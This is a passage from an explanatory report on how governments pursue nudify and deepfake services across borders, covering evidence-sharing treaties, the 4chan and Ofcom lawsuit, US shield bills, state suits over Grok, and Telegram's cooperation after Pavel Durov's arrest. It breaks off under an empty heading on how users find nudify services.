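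The e-Evidence Regulation requires companies that serve EU customers to name a representative in the EU, even if they have no office there. A German prosecutor can therefore send an order to an American host's representative in Ireland without involving the US government. The rules cover hosts, domain registrars and messaging services but exclude financial services, so investigators must get card payment records another way. US law still restricts American companies from giving the contents of communications to foreign governments. An order for a customer's name and login records avoids that conflict, but an order for private messages might not.

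CLOUD Act agreements remove the American restriction for partner countries. The British agreement covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, a threshold that the British offence of supplying a nudify tool just meets. British investigators could use the agreement to identify an Argentine operator through an American email account, but they may not use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States.

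Ratification of the two treaties has been slow. By the end of 2023, only Serbia and Japan had ratified the Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. The UN convention was far from the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect when it opened for signature in Hanoi. Human rights groups also fear that repressive governments will use the UN convention to pursue their critics.

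The UN convention also fits nudify services badly. Members must make it a crime to share intimate images without consent, but the definition covers only recordings that were private when made, and nudify images are usually made from ordinary photos on social media profiles. For crimes the convention doesn't define, its evidence-sharing rules apply only if the maximum sentence is at least four years, and Britain's tool offence carries a maximum of three.

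### A case in which cooperation led to arrests

In November 2024 Danish police arrested a man who ran an online platform where he shared sexual images of children that he had made with AI. Users in many countries had paid a token sum for a password. In Operation Cumberland, the Danish investigators worked with other forces through Europol, the EU's police agency, to find these users. Europol announced in February 2025 that police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 of them, searched 33 homes and seized 173 electronic devices.

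Only 9% of the suspects were under arrest at that point, but most of the arrests had come within the previous few days and Europol expected more. The numbers don't show whether the platform's customers stopped or found the same material elsewhere.

Nobody had to persuade a reluctant government, because police in the operator's country wanted to arrest him and the other forces were dealing with suspects on their own territory. It also helped that sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. Even so, Europol said the investigation was exceptionally hard because some countries had no laws on AI-generated material. Laws on fake nudes of adults differ more, and police may give these cases lower priority, so a similar operation against a nudify service would probably lead to fewer arrests.

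### The US refusal to help France

In a letter dated 17 April 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs refused to help France investigate X. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the letter, but Reuters could not immediately verify the newspaper's account (Sultan, 2026, *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk’s X*).

The Department's main reason was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It accused France of using criminal law to regulate a forum for ideas and opinions, and called the French requests "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding". An official at xAI thanked the Department for rejecting an attempt to make the chief executive and several employees sit for interviews, which suggests that France had asked for help questioning people, whether or not it also asked for documents.

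*Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel, 2026) reported the next day that the Paris prosecutor's office told Reuters it had no knowledge of any such letter. The office added that the French constitution guarantees an independent judiciary. Both accounts could be true, because the letter was only a day old and such a reply would normally go to France's central authority, the justice ministry. The ministry did not answer Reuters' questions.

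The Department's objection fits some parts of the French case better than others. The investigation began with complaints that X's algorithms were biased, and grew to include Holocaust denial, sexual deepfakes and complicity in spreading sexual images of children (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk*). Holocaust denial is a crime in France but protected speech in the United States. Distributing sexual images of children, however, is a serious crime in both countries, and so is publishing many fake nudes without consent.

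The Department apparently treated the case as a whole. The French requests may not have separated the charges, or the Department might have refused even if they had, because the target was a large American company. A request limited to sexual images of children would at least have been harder to describe as censorship. The refusal did not stop the French investigation, because prosecutors could still use their own powers in France, where X has an office.

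### 4chan and Kiwi Farms v. Ofcom

4chan has no office in Britain, so Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect its fines. 4chan and Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, sued Ofcom in Washington to try to resolve the matter in advance.

The dispute began in 2025, when Ofcom asked 4chan for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content. 4chan did not provide them, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that eventually reached £6,000. According to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), Ofcom imposed another £520,000 in March 2026. Of that, £450,000 was for having no age checks, £50,000 was over the risk assessment and £20,000 was over information missing from the terms of service. With the earlier penalties, 4chan owed £546,000.

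The two companies had sued on 27 August 2025, before any of these fines. They said the Online Safety Act would punish speech that the First Amendment protects. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), they also relied on the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which restrict searches and forced self-incrimination, because Ofcom demanded complete answers that might incriminate them, under threat of fines and possibly prison. Their last main argument was based on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields websites from liability for what their users post.

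The companies asked the court for two permanent injunctions, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington. One would have stopped Ofcom from enforcing the Online Safety Act against them. The other would have barred it from sending them any more orders except through the mutual legal assistance treaty.

British law lets Ofcom serve its notices by email. According to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026), a Republican congressman who opposes the practice, Ofcom confirmed in April 2026 that it had sent 197 formal information notices to businesses with American addresses, and almost all of the companies quietly complied. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, counts only four sites that refused, all of them his own clients. Ofcom's opponents have little reason to exaggerate how many companies obey it, so these figures are fairly good evidence that companies usually answer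 a direct letter. If the treaty required each letter to pass through the Justice Department, Ofcom would wait months for information that most companies now provide voluntarily, and the Department could refuse to forward the letters.

The companies also complained that Ofcom was singling out Americans. Techdirt's *When Trolls Take On Tyrants* quotes their claim that the first four social media services Ofcom targeted were all American. Four is a small sample, and many social media companies are American, so this doesn't show much about Ofcom's motives.

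On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally bars suits against foreign governments and their agencies in American courts. The companies relied on its exception for commercial activity, which applies when a foreign government acts as a private business would. The judge found that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses don't do. He wrote that the companies had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield ...".

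The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the Constitution or whether an American court would enforce its fines. As Curcio notes, the companies can still raise their objections in the British courts or in an American court if Ofcom tries to collect the fines there.

Winning the lawsuit brought Ofcom no closer to collecting the £520,000. After the ruling, it sent 4chan the payment details. Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

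### Why courts don't collect another state's fines

If Ofcom asked an American court to collect a fine, it would face a rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The US Supreme Court later explained that the rule depends on whether a payment punishes a wrong to the public or compensates a private person. Ofcom's fines go to the British Treasury rather than to victims, so they look penal.

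The rule keeps one state from exercising its power inside another, and spares judges from deciding which foreign laws deserve support. English courts apply a similar rule. In 1955 the House of Lords refused to let the Indian government collect tax from a company in England, so an American agency trying to collect a public fine in London would face much the same problem.

Governments can agree to make exceptions. EU countries enforce each other's criminal fines and some administrative ones, an arrangement Britain left with Brexit. Australia and New Zealand enforce many of each other's civil penalties. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, as the law firm Katten points out, so it does not give Ofcom another route. Katten also notes that the Online Safety Act includes some criminal offences, which could allow mutual legal assistance or extradition. That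 might help Ofcom pursue individuals, but it would not require an American court to collect an unpaid civil fine.

Judge Contreras commented on collection even though the case did not require it. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), a party's account, quotes his comments. He cited a 1995 decision in which the same court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. He added that American courts are "not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments", whether or not those judgments are constitutional.

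Byrne concludes that Ofcom cannot enforce the Online Safety Act in America. This is probably right for fines, but it goes further than Judge Contreras did. Contreras wrote that the companies could avoid a British judgment on constitutional grounds "if indeed Plaintiffs are correct", without saying that they were. Melanie Dawes of Ofcom conceded to MPs in October that the regulator may be unable to recover some fines if foreign courts obstruct it.

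4chan's free-speech defence may also be weakest against the largest fine, the £450,000 for missing age checks, which makes up 87% of the £520,000 total. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. That law applies to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, so 4chan could argue that it is different because its forum covers many other subjects. Still, an American judge might decide that a British age-check rule is compatible with the First Amendment and that the only reason not to collect the fine is that it is a penalty.

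Someone harmed by a nudify site may have better prospects than Ofcom. If she sued an American operator in Britain and won damages, the rule against enforcing foreign penalties should not apply, because the money would compensate her. She would still have to identify the operator, pay for lawyers in two countries and persuade the American court that the judgment did not violate the First Amendment.

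### The proposed shield laws

American courts already tend to refuse to enforce foreign fines, but Ofcom's critics want Congress to go further with a shield law, which stops a country's courts from enforcing certain foreign orders against its own people and companies. Congress has two main proposals. The GRANITE Act is H.R. 10174 in the House and S. 5478 in the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act is H.R. 10309 in the House, according to the account that Tsai quotes. Both were still bills in October 2026, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

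Davidson introduced HOMEFRONT on 8 September 2026, a week before the 4chan ruling. It would prohibit American courts from enforcing foreign "censorship" laws that are inconsistent with the First Amendment. It would also bar the government from helping to enforce those laws or investigate violations of them, and from extraditing anyone for violating them. Americans targeted by a foreign regulator could sue it in the United States.

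The federal GRANITE bill would likewise stop federal and state courts from enforcing such foreign orders, and it would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. R Street, a free-market think tank that supports the bill, says in *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* that people could ask a court to declare an order unenforceable but could not win damages. If either bill passed, 4chan could sue again and might get a ruling on the First Amendment.

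Byrne first conceived of GRANITE as a much harsher law. His model bill set minimum damages of $10 million per violation, according to *Wyoming’s GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* (Allaire, 2026). Wyoming's version reduced the minimum to $1 million or 10% of the company's annual US revenue, and barred state employees from honouring mutual legal assistance requests in cases about protected speech. The state's House of Representatives passed it by 46 votes to 12 in February 2026 and sent it to the state Senate. The part about suing regulators would probably have failed in federal court, though, because a state can't remove a foreign government's immunity.

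#### The free-speech case and the reply

Supporters argue that foreign rules affect what Americans can read. R Street points out that platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so a company that deletes a post to satisfy British or EU regulators may delete it for American readers too. The threatened fines are large enough to make companies cautious. Congress did something similar in 2010, when it unanimously passed the SPEECH Act, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

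The principle is reasonable in many cases. Russian courts have fined Western technology companies over posts about the war in Ukraine, and few people in Britain would want an English court to collect those fines. An American who thinks parts of the Online Safety Act are censorship can ask for the same protection against Ofcom.

The counterargument is that shielding companies from foreign regulators can also protect those whose services harm people abroad. A woman in Leeds can't vote in American elections or easily sue in American courts, and a British regulator may be the only authority with a duty to protect her. If an American company makes fake nudes of her and the United States refuses to let Britain act, she depends on an American prosecutor taking up her case.

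How far the bills would protect such a company depends on how courts read them. The United States punishes the publication of many fake nudes, so a foreign law against the same conduct isn't obviously inconsistent with the First Amendment. Under HOMEFRONT, a judge could decide that a fine for publishing those images falls outside the shield. But the Online Safety Act also covers content that is lawful in the United States, so if the judge assessed the Act as a whole, a nudify service could benefit from a shield that Congress designed for political speech.

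The bills might change little about fines, because foreign regulators can rarely collect them in America. HOMEFRONT's restriction on official help could matter more, because investigators now rely on that help to get evidence. It could legally require the Justice Department to refuse in cases like the French one, where the department had a choice. The threat of a lawsuit in Washington might also make regulators more reluctant to write to American companies. Almost all of those companies have been answering Ofcom's letters, so sending fewer could hurt Ofcom more than losing a few fines it was unlikely to collect.

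### When American authorities act themselves

American authorities have pursued Grok on their own. In January 2026 California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop breaking state law and report within five days on what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. In a separate letter that month, 35 attorneys general from states and territories asked how xAI would stop Grok from producing nonconsensual intimate images, remove existing ones and act against the users responsible. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists Wyoming among the signatories. A month later Wyoming's House voted to shield American companies from foreign regulators. The two positions are compatible if Wyoming objects to foreign regulators making the rules rather than to rules against these images.

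Virginia and Oregon went further on 23 November 2026 and sued the company that now owns X, xAI and Grok. These were the first lawsuits by US states over Grok's sexual images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026), which gives the company's name as SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. The two states filed separately but coordinated their cases and hired the same outside law firm. They allege that the company promoted a "spicy mode" that could turn an existing photo of a real person, including a child, into a sexual image or video.

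Both states rely on consumer protection law, Chen reported in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says xAI and X repeatedly told consumers they were protected from abuse when they weren't. This approach may avoid some of the difficulties Ofcom and the French prosecutors met. The First Amendment gives a company little protection for misleading its customers about a product. Section 230 mainly protects websites from liability for material that other people create, and Grok makes the images itself.

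Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation, according to Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*. If a court counted 10,000 images as separate violations, the maximum would be $25 million:

$2,500 × 10,000 = $25 million

A court might count the violations differently, but either way a state could collect from the company's American assets. A judge can also order the company to hand over internal documents and change its product, without waiting for a foreign ministry to forward a request.

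The company disputes the accusations. According to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), it says that users who made prohibited images deliberately broke its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. The courts have not ruled on either case. The suits came ten months after the attorneys general wrote to xAI, so domestic action was no quicker than an average request for mutual legal assistance.

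People in other countries would benefit if the lawsuits led the company to change Grok everywhere. But the company might add safeguards only for American users, much as nudify sites have blocked one country at a time. Virginia and Oregon are suing on behalf of their own consumers, so they have no particular reason to object.

Small nudify companies attract less attention from their own governments, and some operate where the law doesn't forbid what they do. When eSafety warned the British company behind three large nudify services in September 2025, supplying such a tool was not yet a crime in Britain. It became one in June 2026, so British police could now investigate a company like that themselves.

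## Holding executives personally liable

Executive liability makes owners and managers personally answerable in law for what their company does or fails to do. It can give authorities leverage even when a company dissolves itself or moves its money abroad, because the person who runs it still has to live somewhere and usually wants to travel. The best-documented case is that of Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, whom French police arrested in August 2024. Telegram gave police far more data after the arrest than before. French prosecutors have since tried to question Elon Musk about X and Grok, but he has stayed away.

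### What a manager can be liable for

The most serious accusation is complicity in users' crimes. Under French law, an accomplice must knowingly help someone prepare or commit an offence. An executive who runs an app with hundreds of millions of users can't know about most of its users' crimes, so a prosecutor has to show that the executive knew broadly what was happening and let it continue. Ignored warnings and police requests can help prove this. In 2023, France also made it an offence for people who run certain online platforms to knowingly allow plainly illegal sales on them.

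A manager may also be liable if the company refused to answer lawful requests for information. Refusal is usually easier to prove than complicity, since the prosecutor needs to show only that a valid request reached the company and that nobody answered it. French judges accused Durov of both.

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* is much narrower. When Ofcom demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then fails to answer or gives false information, the named manager also commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Other officers can be liable if they consented to the company's offence, connived in it or allowed it through neglect. Defying a final Ofcom decision is a crime only when it breaches certain requirements about child sexual abuse or children's safety. Some of these offences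 carry up to two years in prison.

A British manager therefore doesn't commit a crime under the Act merely because users share fake nudes or because the company breaches its general safety duties. An unpaid fine is a debt rather than an offence. The rule on named managers also does little against a hidden operator, who can decline to name anyone.

The newer offence of supplying a nudify tool is more useful against these services. Managers who consent to or connive in the offence face up to three years in prison, even if no regulator has written to them first.

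### The arrest of Pavel Durov

French police detained Durov when his private plane landed at Le Bourget, north of Paris. After four days in custody, he went before investigating judges, who direct serious criminal investigations in France. The judges placed him under formal investigation and set bail at €5 million, according to Fortune's *French prosecutors charge Telegram founder Pavel Durov with ‘complicity’ in illegal acts* (2024). They also barred him from leaving the country. English-language reports usually call being placed under formal investigation a charge, but the judges decide only later whether to send the case to trial.

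Prosecutors said they sought a warrant after realising how many investigations Telegram was holding up. Uren (2025) reports in *Telegram Is Cooperating with Authorities, for Now* that Telegram left 2,460 legal requests unanswered from 2013 to 2024.

Telegram changed its public position within a month. Fortune (2024) reported that Durov acknowledged "growing pains" in early September and promised to tackle criminal abuse. On 23 September he announced that Telegram would give the authorities users' phone numbers and IP addresses in response to valid legal requests. The company's earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism cases and stated that no such disclosure had ever happened, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops*.

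### Telegram's figures before and after

Telegram reports its disclosures through a chatbot that shows people only their own country's figures, so two researchers collected reports from users around the world and published them together.

| Place | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 requests, 108 users (January to September 2024) | 886 requests, 2,145 users (October to December 2024) |
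| France | 4 requests, 17 users (January to March 2024) | 668 requests, 1,425 users (January to March 2025) |
| India | 2,461 requests (January to March 2024) | More than 9,000 requests (January to March 2025) |
| Worldwide | 5,826 users (January to March 2024) | 22,777 users (January to March 2025) |

404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* gives the total for the year as 900 requests affecting 2,253 users, and the later American figures are that total minus the nine-month count. Telegram went from fulfilling fewer than two American requests a month to about 295. Some of those were probably old requests it had left unanswered, because the quarterly number fell to 576 at the start of 2025, according to Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. That was still 41 times the total for the first nine months of 2024.

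Telegram fulfilled 945 requests affecting 2,237 people in Germany during 2024, and 142 requests affecting 293 people in the UK, according to BGNES's *Personal data of 40 Bulgarians declassified by Telegram*. These totals cover months before and after the CEO's arrest. SecurityWeek's *Telegram Shared Data of Thousands of Users After CEO’s Arrest* reports that the researchers' data show a surge in the last quarter of the year.

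Telegram counts only the requests it fulfilled, so these figures don't give a compliance rate. If French police sent 100 requests in early 2024, Telegram's four disclosures would amount to 4%. If they sent only five requests in the form Telegram accepted, the rate would be 80%, and the later increase would mostly reflect more police using that form.

### Sexual deepfakes in South Korea

In August 2024, South Korea learned that university students had made AI pornography with the faces of female classmates, and many similar cases on Telegram followed. Seoul police opened an inquiry into Telegram for abetting the crimes. Woo Jong-soo, head of the National Office of Investigation, said they were acting "as France has done", The Korea Times (2024) reported. He complained that Telegram had not answered requests for account information in earlier cases. The police were also examining eight bots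 that made deepfake pornography, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *South Korea Police Investigates Telegram Over Deepfake Porn*.

Telegram responded almost at once. By 4 September it had apologised to the Korea Communications Standards Commission, the regulator that asks platforms to remove illegal content, and deleted 25 videos, according to DW's *South Korea* (2024). It met the regulator in person at the end of the month and promised to remove illegal material promptly, including drug and gambling content.

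#### Removals

Daum's *Telegram deletes 25 deepfake videos at Korea's request* explains that Telegram had been deleting content at the regulator's request since 2019 but hadn't confirmed the deletions, so officials had to check each one themselves. Soyoung Park, who works for South Korea's media regulator, said that reporting content before Durov's arrest had felt like yelling into the void. After the arrest, Telegram removed what her office flagged and sent updates, usually within a day. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest that removals improved less than communication did.

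#### Data and arrests

The change in data supply was clearer. By March 2025, the police had a hotline to Telegram that handled about three inquiries a day, and the company usually answered within 24 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (2025). *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations* (Choi, 2025) reported that, according to police in June, Telegram had responded to more than 95% of their requests since October and supplied over 1,000 sets of user data. The French and American figures don't include a compliance rate like this, although a response doesn't always include the requested data.

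The data led police to arrest the leader of a group that had sexually exploited 234 people, 159 of them minors, over nearly five years. Police arrested 14 alleged members in all. They also identified 73 people suspected of supplying the group with deepfakes, often of people they knew, and arrested 40 of them, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. At least one of the 40 had been in custody since 2023, so Telegram's new cooperation can't account for every arrest.

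The national totals are even harder to attribute to Telegram. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reported that South Korean police arrested 3,557 people for digital sexual violence between November 2024 and October 2025. Of these, 1,438 were suspected of deepfake offences. Total arrests were 47.8% higher than a year earlier, but according to The Korea Herald, police attributed the rise partly to better AI tools and a broader criminal law.

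Police were also trying harder. They had already arrested 387 deepfake suspects in 2024 by the time Telegram began to cooperate. After an intensive crackdown started that August, reports rose from fewer than two a day to nearly 13, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. Arrests would probably have increased even if Telegram had not cooperated.

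#### Whether the bots disappeared

None of this shows that there were fewer nudify bots. In October 2024, after Telegram changed its policy, the magazine Wired counted at least 50 of them on the app, with a claimed total of four million monthly users. Telegram removed the bots after Wired asked about them. A bot is an account connected to software that runs elsewhere, so its operator can open a new account and continue.

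Evidence from fraud, not nudify services, suggests that many would. In May 2025 Telegram closed two huge marketplaces that served online scammers. Uren reported that one of them soon posted new Telegram addresses and that a related marketplace gained 30% more users. Late in 2025 Telegram was still a "key hub" for illegal content in South Korea, according to Asia News Network's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*.

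Some offenders left Telegram for messaging apps that are less able or less willing to help police, including Signal, Viber and SimpleX. Police and outside experts noticed this shift but published no estimate of its size. Arrest totals can't show whether abuse fell, because they rise both when police work harder and when more people commit crimes.

### Whether the arrest caused the change

The timing suggests that the arrest made Telegram cooperate more, and police who dealt with the company agree. A French gendarme who investigates cybercrime told Wired that the difference was "night and day". He was not working on Durov's case, so he had less reason than the prosecutors on it to exaggerate the effect. Belgian prosecutors also noticed an improvement.

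Durov disputes that anything important changed. In a Telegram post on 2 October 2024, he wrote that the company had been able to disclose phone numbers and IP addresses since 2018. He said that in each of the first three quarters of 2024 it had met more than 2,000 requests from India and between 63 and 75 from Brazil. He attributed the recent rise in European requests to authorities starting to use the correct address, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide.

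The Indian and Brazilian figures do show that Telegram was not refusing everyone, which contradicts what it told its users. Its website had claimed that it had disclosed "0 bytes of user data" to governments, and it later changed "data" to "messages", as Pixel Envy's *Pavel Durov Is an Unreliable Narrator* points out.

The explanation about addresses accounts for only part of the increase. Durov himself said the European address had been public only since early 2024, but the unanswered French requests went back to 2013. Telegram also began answering far more requests from American and Korean police, who don't make them under the Digital Services Act. Some of the rise in France could still have come from police learning where to write.

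A general increase in requests doesn't explain the French figures either. India is a useful comparison because Telegram was already cooperating there before the arrest. Its fulfilled requests rose about 3.7 times between early 2024 and early 2025. If French requests had grown at the same rate, the four from early 2024 would have become about 15:

4 × 3.7 ≈ 15

Telegram actually fulfilled 668. The comparison is crude, because the two countries have different police forces and the new policy may have caused part of India's increase. But the difference is far too large for a worldwide trend to be the main reason.

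Telegram probably had commercial reasons both to change and not to change. Kim Seung-joo, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told AFP that Telegram risked losing its "biggest sales point", according to Digital Journal. Advertisers and investors tend to avoid an app known for crime, but they had the same concern before August 2024, and Telegram had not changed much in response.

In South Korea, the effect of the arrest is hard to separate from that of the local investigation, because Telegram apologised just after police announced that they were looking into the company. But the police were openly following the French example, and Telegram had reason to take the threat more seriously because its founder could not leave France. The arrest was probably the main cause of the improvement in France and the United States, and an important cause in South Korea.

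It is less clear how long the effect lasts. The worldwide counts above stop in March 2025 and the Korean ones in June 2025, when Durov was still under travel restrictions. Uren doubted at the time that Durov's commitment would last. Figures from 2026 would be a better test, since he could travel freely by then.

### The case two years later

French judges have gradually relaxed the restrictions on Durov. From July 2025 they let him spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates, where Telegram is based, and that November they lifted the travel ban, according to Coinspeaker's *Telegram CEO Pavel Durov Clarifies Data Sharing Policy*.

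The investigation has moved much more slowly than Telegram did in changing its policy. KP.UA's *Дурова допитали у Франції вчетверте* reported that in July 2026 the judges questioned Durov for a fourth time, for more than six hours. No trial had been reported by late 2026.

Durov denies the accusations. When the judges first questioned him in December 2024, he acknowledged that criminals were increasingly using Telegram but denied creating it for them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025). His lawyers have asked for a dismissal. After the July 2026 questioning, they said investigators had still produced no evidence for the charges, InternetUA's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026) reported.

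The defence's complaint about delay is reasonable. Durov spent four days in custody and more than a year under travel restrictions without a court deciding whether he had committed a crime. Telegram's increased cooperation doesn't prove that he had, since an innocent executive would also have had good reasons to cooperate. If a court eventually acquits him, France will have gained most of the benefit of the prosecution from accusations it could not prove.

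### The French investigation of X

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit, which led the Durov investigation, is also pursuing X. Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the unit, began investigating the platform's algorithms in January 2025. A year later, two members of parliament complained that Grok had produced thousands of sexual deepfakes, and prosecutors added the deepfakes to the case. That offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

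On 3 February 2026, gendarmes searched X's Paris offices with Europol present. Prosecutors then summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, as the people who had managed the platform in fact and in law. Neither came. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that the prosecutor's office said their absence would not stop the investigation.

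By then the US Justice Department had refused to help. On 7 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge, as in Durov's case. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. The judges could summon them for this purpose or, if they didn't appear, issue a warrant with the same legal effect.

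Musk can therefore avoid French police by staying out of France, but he can't stop the case. A warrant could also restrict his travel elsewhere in the EU, because member countries generally arrest suspects for one another. That could make it harder for him to visit the factory near Berlin owned by Tesla, his car company.

In a book published on 2 September, Brousse was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. X had already called the investigation political, and it now has another reason to question the prosecutor's impartiality because she argued her case in a book while judges were considering it. Brousse says she has "far more to lose than to gain".

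The companies have also tried to hold users responsible. In July xAI sued a user whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Blaming users would be a good argument against complicity if they had to work hard to defeat the safeguards, but a much weaker one if ordinary requests produced the images and managers knew this.

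### Why France had more influence over Durov

Police arrested Durov in France, and he couldn't leave while Telegram was deciding what to do. Musk was in no comparable danger. Uren (2026) remarks in *Musk Snubs French Authorities* that a lawyer would be unlikely to recommend that Musk visit Paris.

Their citizenship matters too. Durov holds French and Russian passports, so France was prosecuting one of its own citizens. Musk is American, and his government has defended him. The Kremlin warned in 2024 that a case against Durov without serious evidence would amount to intimidation, but it had no practical way to get him released.

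France can reach X's local business more easily than Telegram's because X has offices in Paris that police can search, as well as staff and income from French advertisers. Telegram's legal representative in the EU is in Belgium, so the Belgian regulator supervises the company under the Digital Services Act (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, European Commission). French authorities therefore had few ways to put pressure on the company itself, which made its founder's visit to Paris unusually valuable to them.

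The demands on the two companies also differ. France mainly wanted Telegram to answer police requests, which it could do with a few more employees and no changes to the app. Telegram can also read most of its users' chats, so it couldn't claim that moderation was impossible. Prosecutors object to X's algorithm and to Grok's image tools and answers about the Holocaust, so Musk might have to change products he has publicly defended. Uren adds that X enforces its rules, though imperfectly, while criminal marketplaces had flourished on Telegram, so a charge of complicity may be harder to prove against Musk.

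A nudify operator has neither man's advantages once police know who they are. Few governments would risk a diplomatic dispute to protect someone who sells fake nudes. But police often don't know the operator's name, and an operator who knows that a country wants to arrest them can avoid traveling there.

### Objections to personal liability

Companies worry that governments will treat local employees as hostages. A sales manager in Paris can't redesign Grok, but police can question her more easily than they can question Musk. According to xAI, France sought interviews with several employees as well as the chief executive. This risk also encourages companies to keep no staff in strict countries. In 2024, for example, X removed its legal representative from Brazil during a dispute, although it later backed down.

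Legislators can reduce this risk by limiting liability to people with real authority. The British Act does this to some extent, since the company names a senior manager, who can avoid liability by taking reasonable steps. The objection applies poorly to Durov, who founded Telegram and controlled its policy.

Another concern is that managers who fear prison will remove too much. The company pays a fine, but the manager would serve a prison sentence, and gains little personally by leaving a doubtful post online. This is a strong argument against holding executives liable for everything their users publish. It is a weaker argument against making it an offence to ignore a court order about a specific image or account, because the manager can comply without searching for anything else.

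Managers may also hand over too much data. The number of users whose data Telegram disclosed rose from 5,826 to 22,777, but these totals don't separate users suspected of child abuse from those who had merely displeased a government. Nearly 10,000 of the 22,777 were in India. If Telegram published the offence behind each request and the number of requests it refused, outsiders could judge whether it protects activists, as Durov says it does.

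Authoritarian governments can also use personal liability to silence critics. In July 2026 Russia issued an international wanted notice for Durov (Euronews, *La Russie émet un avis de recherche international*, 2026). Two years earlier, Russia's spokesman had warned France against intimidating him. An executive who might be arrested in Moscow as well as Paris could obey both governments, including when Russia wants to identify its opponents.

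President Emmanuel Macron replied in 2024 that the arrest was "in no way a political decision" and that judges would decide the matter. France does differ from Russia in having independent judges, a right of appeal and public trials. Russia also didn't need a French example to put pressure on Durov, since it had done so over his earlier social network, VK, long before France arrested him. But the longer the French case goes on without a trial, the harder it is for France to cite those safeguards.

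### Prosecuting the people who run abuse services

Complicity is a difficult charge to bring against an executive like Durov because most people use his service lawfully. The owner of a nudify service sells the abuse directly, so a prosecutor can often charge them with the main offence. Personal liability also makes it harder to escape punishment by closing a company. Itai Tech had applied to be struck off the British register before Ofcom fined it, but an owner can still be prosecuted after taking that step.

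Korean police have also arrested two suspects, one of them a teenager, who allegedly ran a Telegram channel that sold sexual deepfakes between November 2023 and July 2024. Police opened cases against 24 buyers as well. The suspects are accused of selling finished images and videos rather than access to a nudify tool. The man Danish police arrested in 2024 also sold access to images of children that he had made himself.

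In both investigations, the operators were in the country whose police wanted them. Most of the people Korean police arrest over deepfakes are easier to find than the tools' makers, and about 62% of those arrested are teenagers. Prosecuting them may deter classmates from doing the same, but it leaves the bot running for its other customers.

Britain's tool offence lets police charge a tool's maker without proving who made any particular image. But the offence is only a few months old, and an investigation that needs evidence from a foreign host could easily take longer than that. The first defendants will probably be people who live in Britain or return there.

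## Pressure on app stores, search engines and advertising

A nudify operator who stays anonymous and avoids strict countries still needs customers, who come through app stores, search engines, advertisements and forum links. Apple, Google and Meta run some of the largest of these channels, and they have offices, staff and money in many of the countries whose regulators can't find the operator. All three publish rules against nudify tools, so a government can ask them to enforce their own policies without waiting for a new law.

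Apple and Google removed dozens of apps in 2026 after outsiders reported them, and Meta has taken down thousands of advertisements, but researchers found more each time they looked again.

### How users find nudify services

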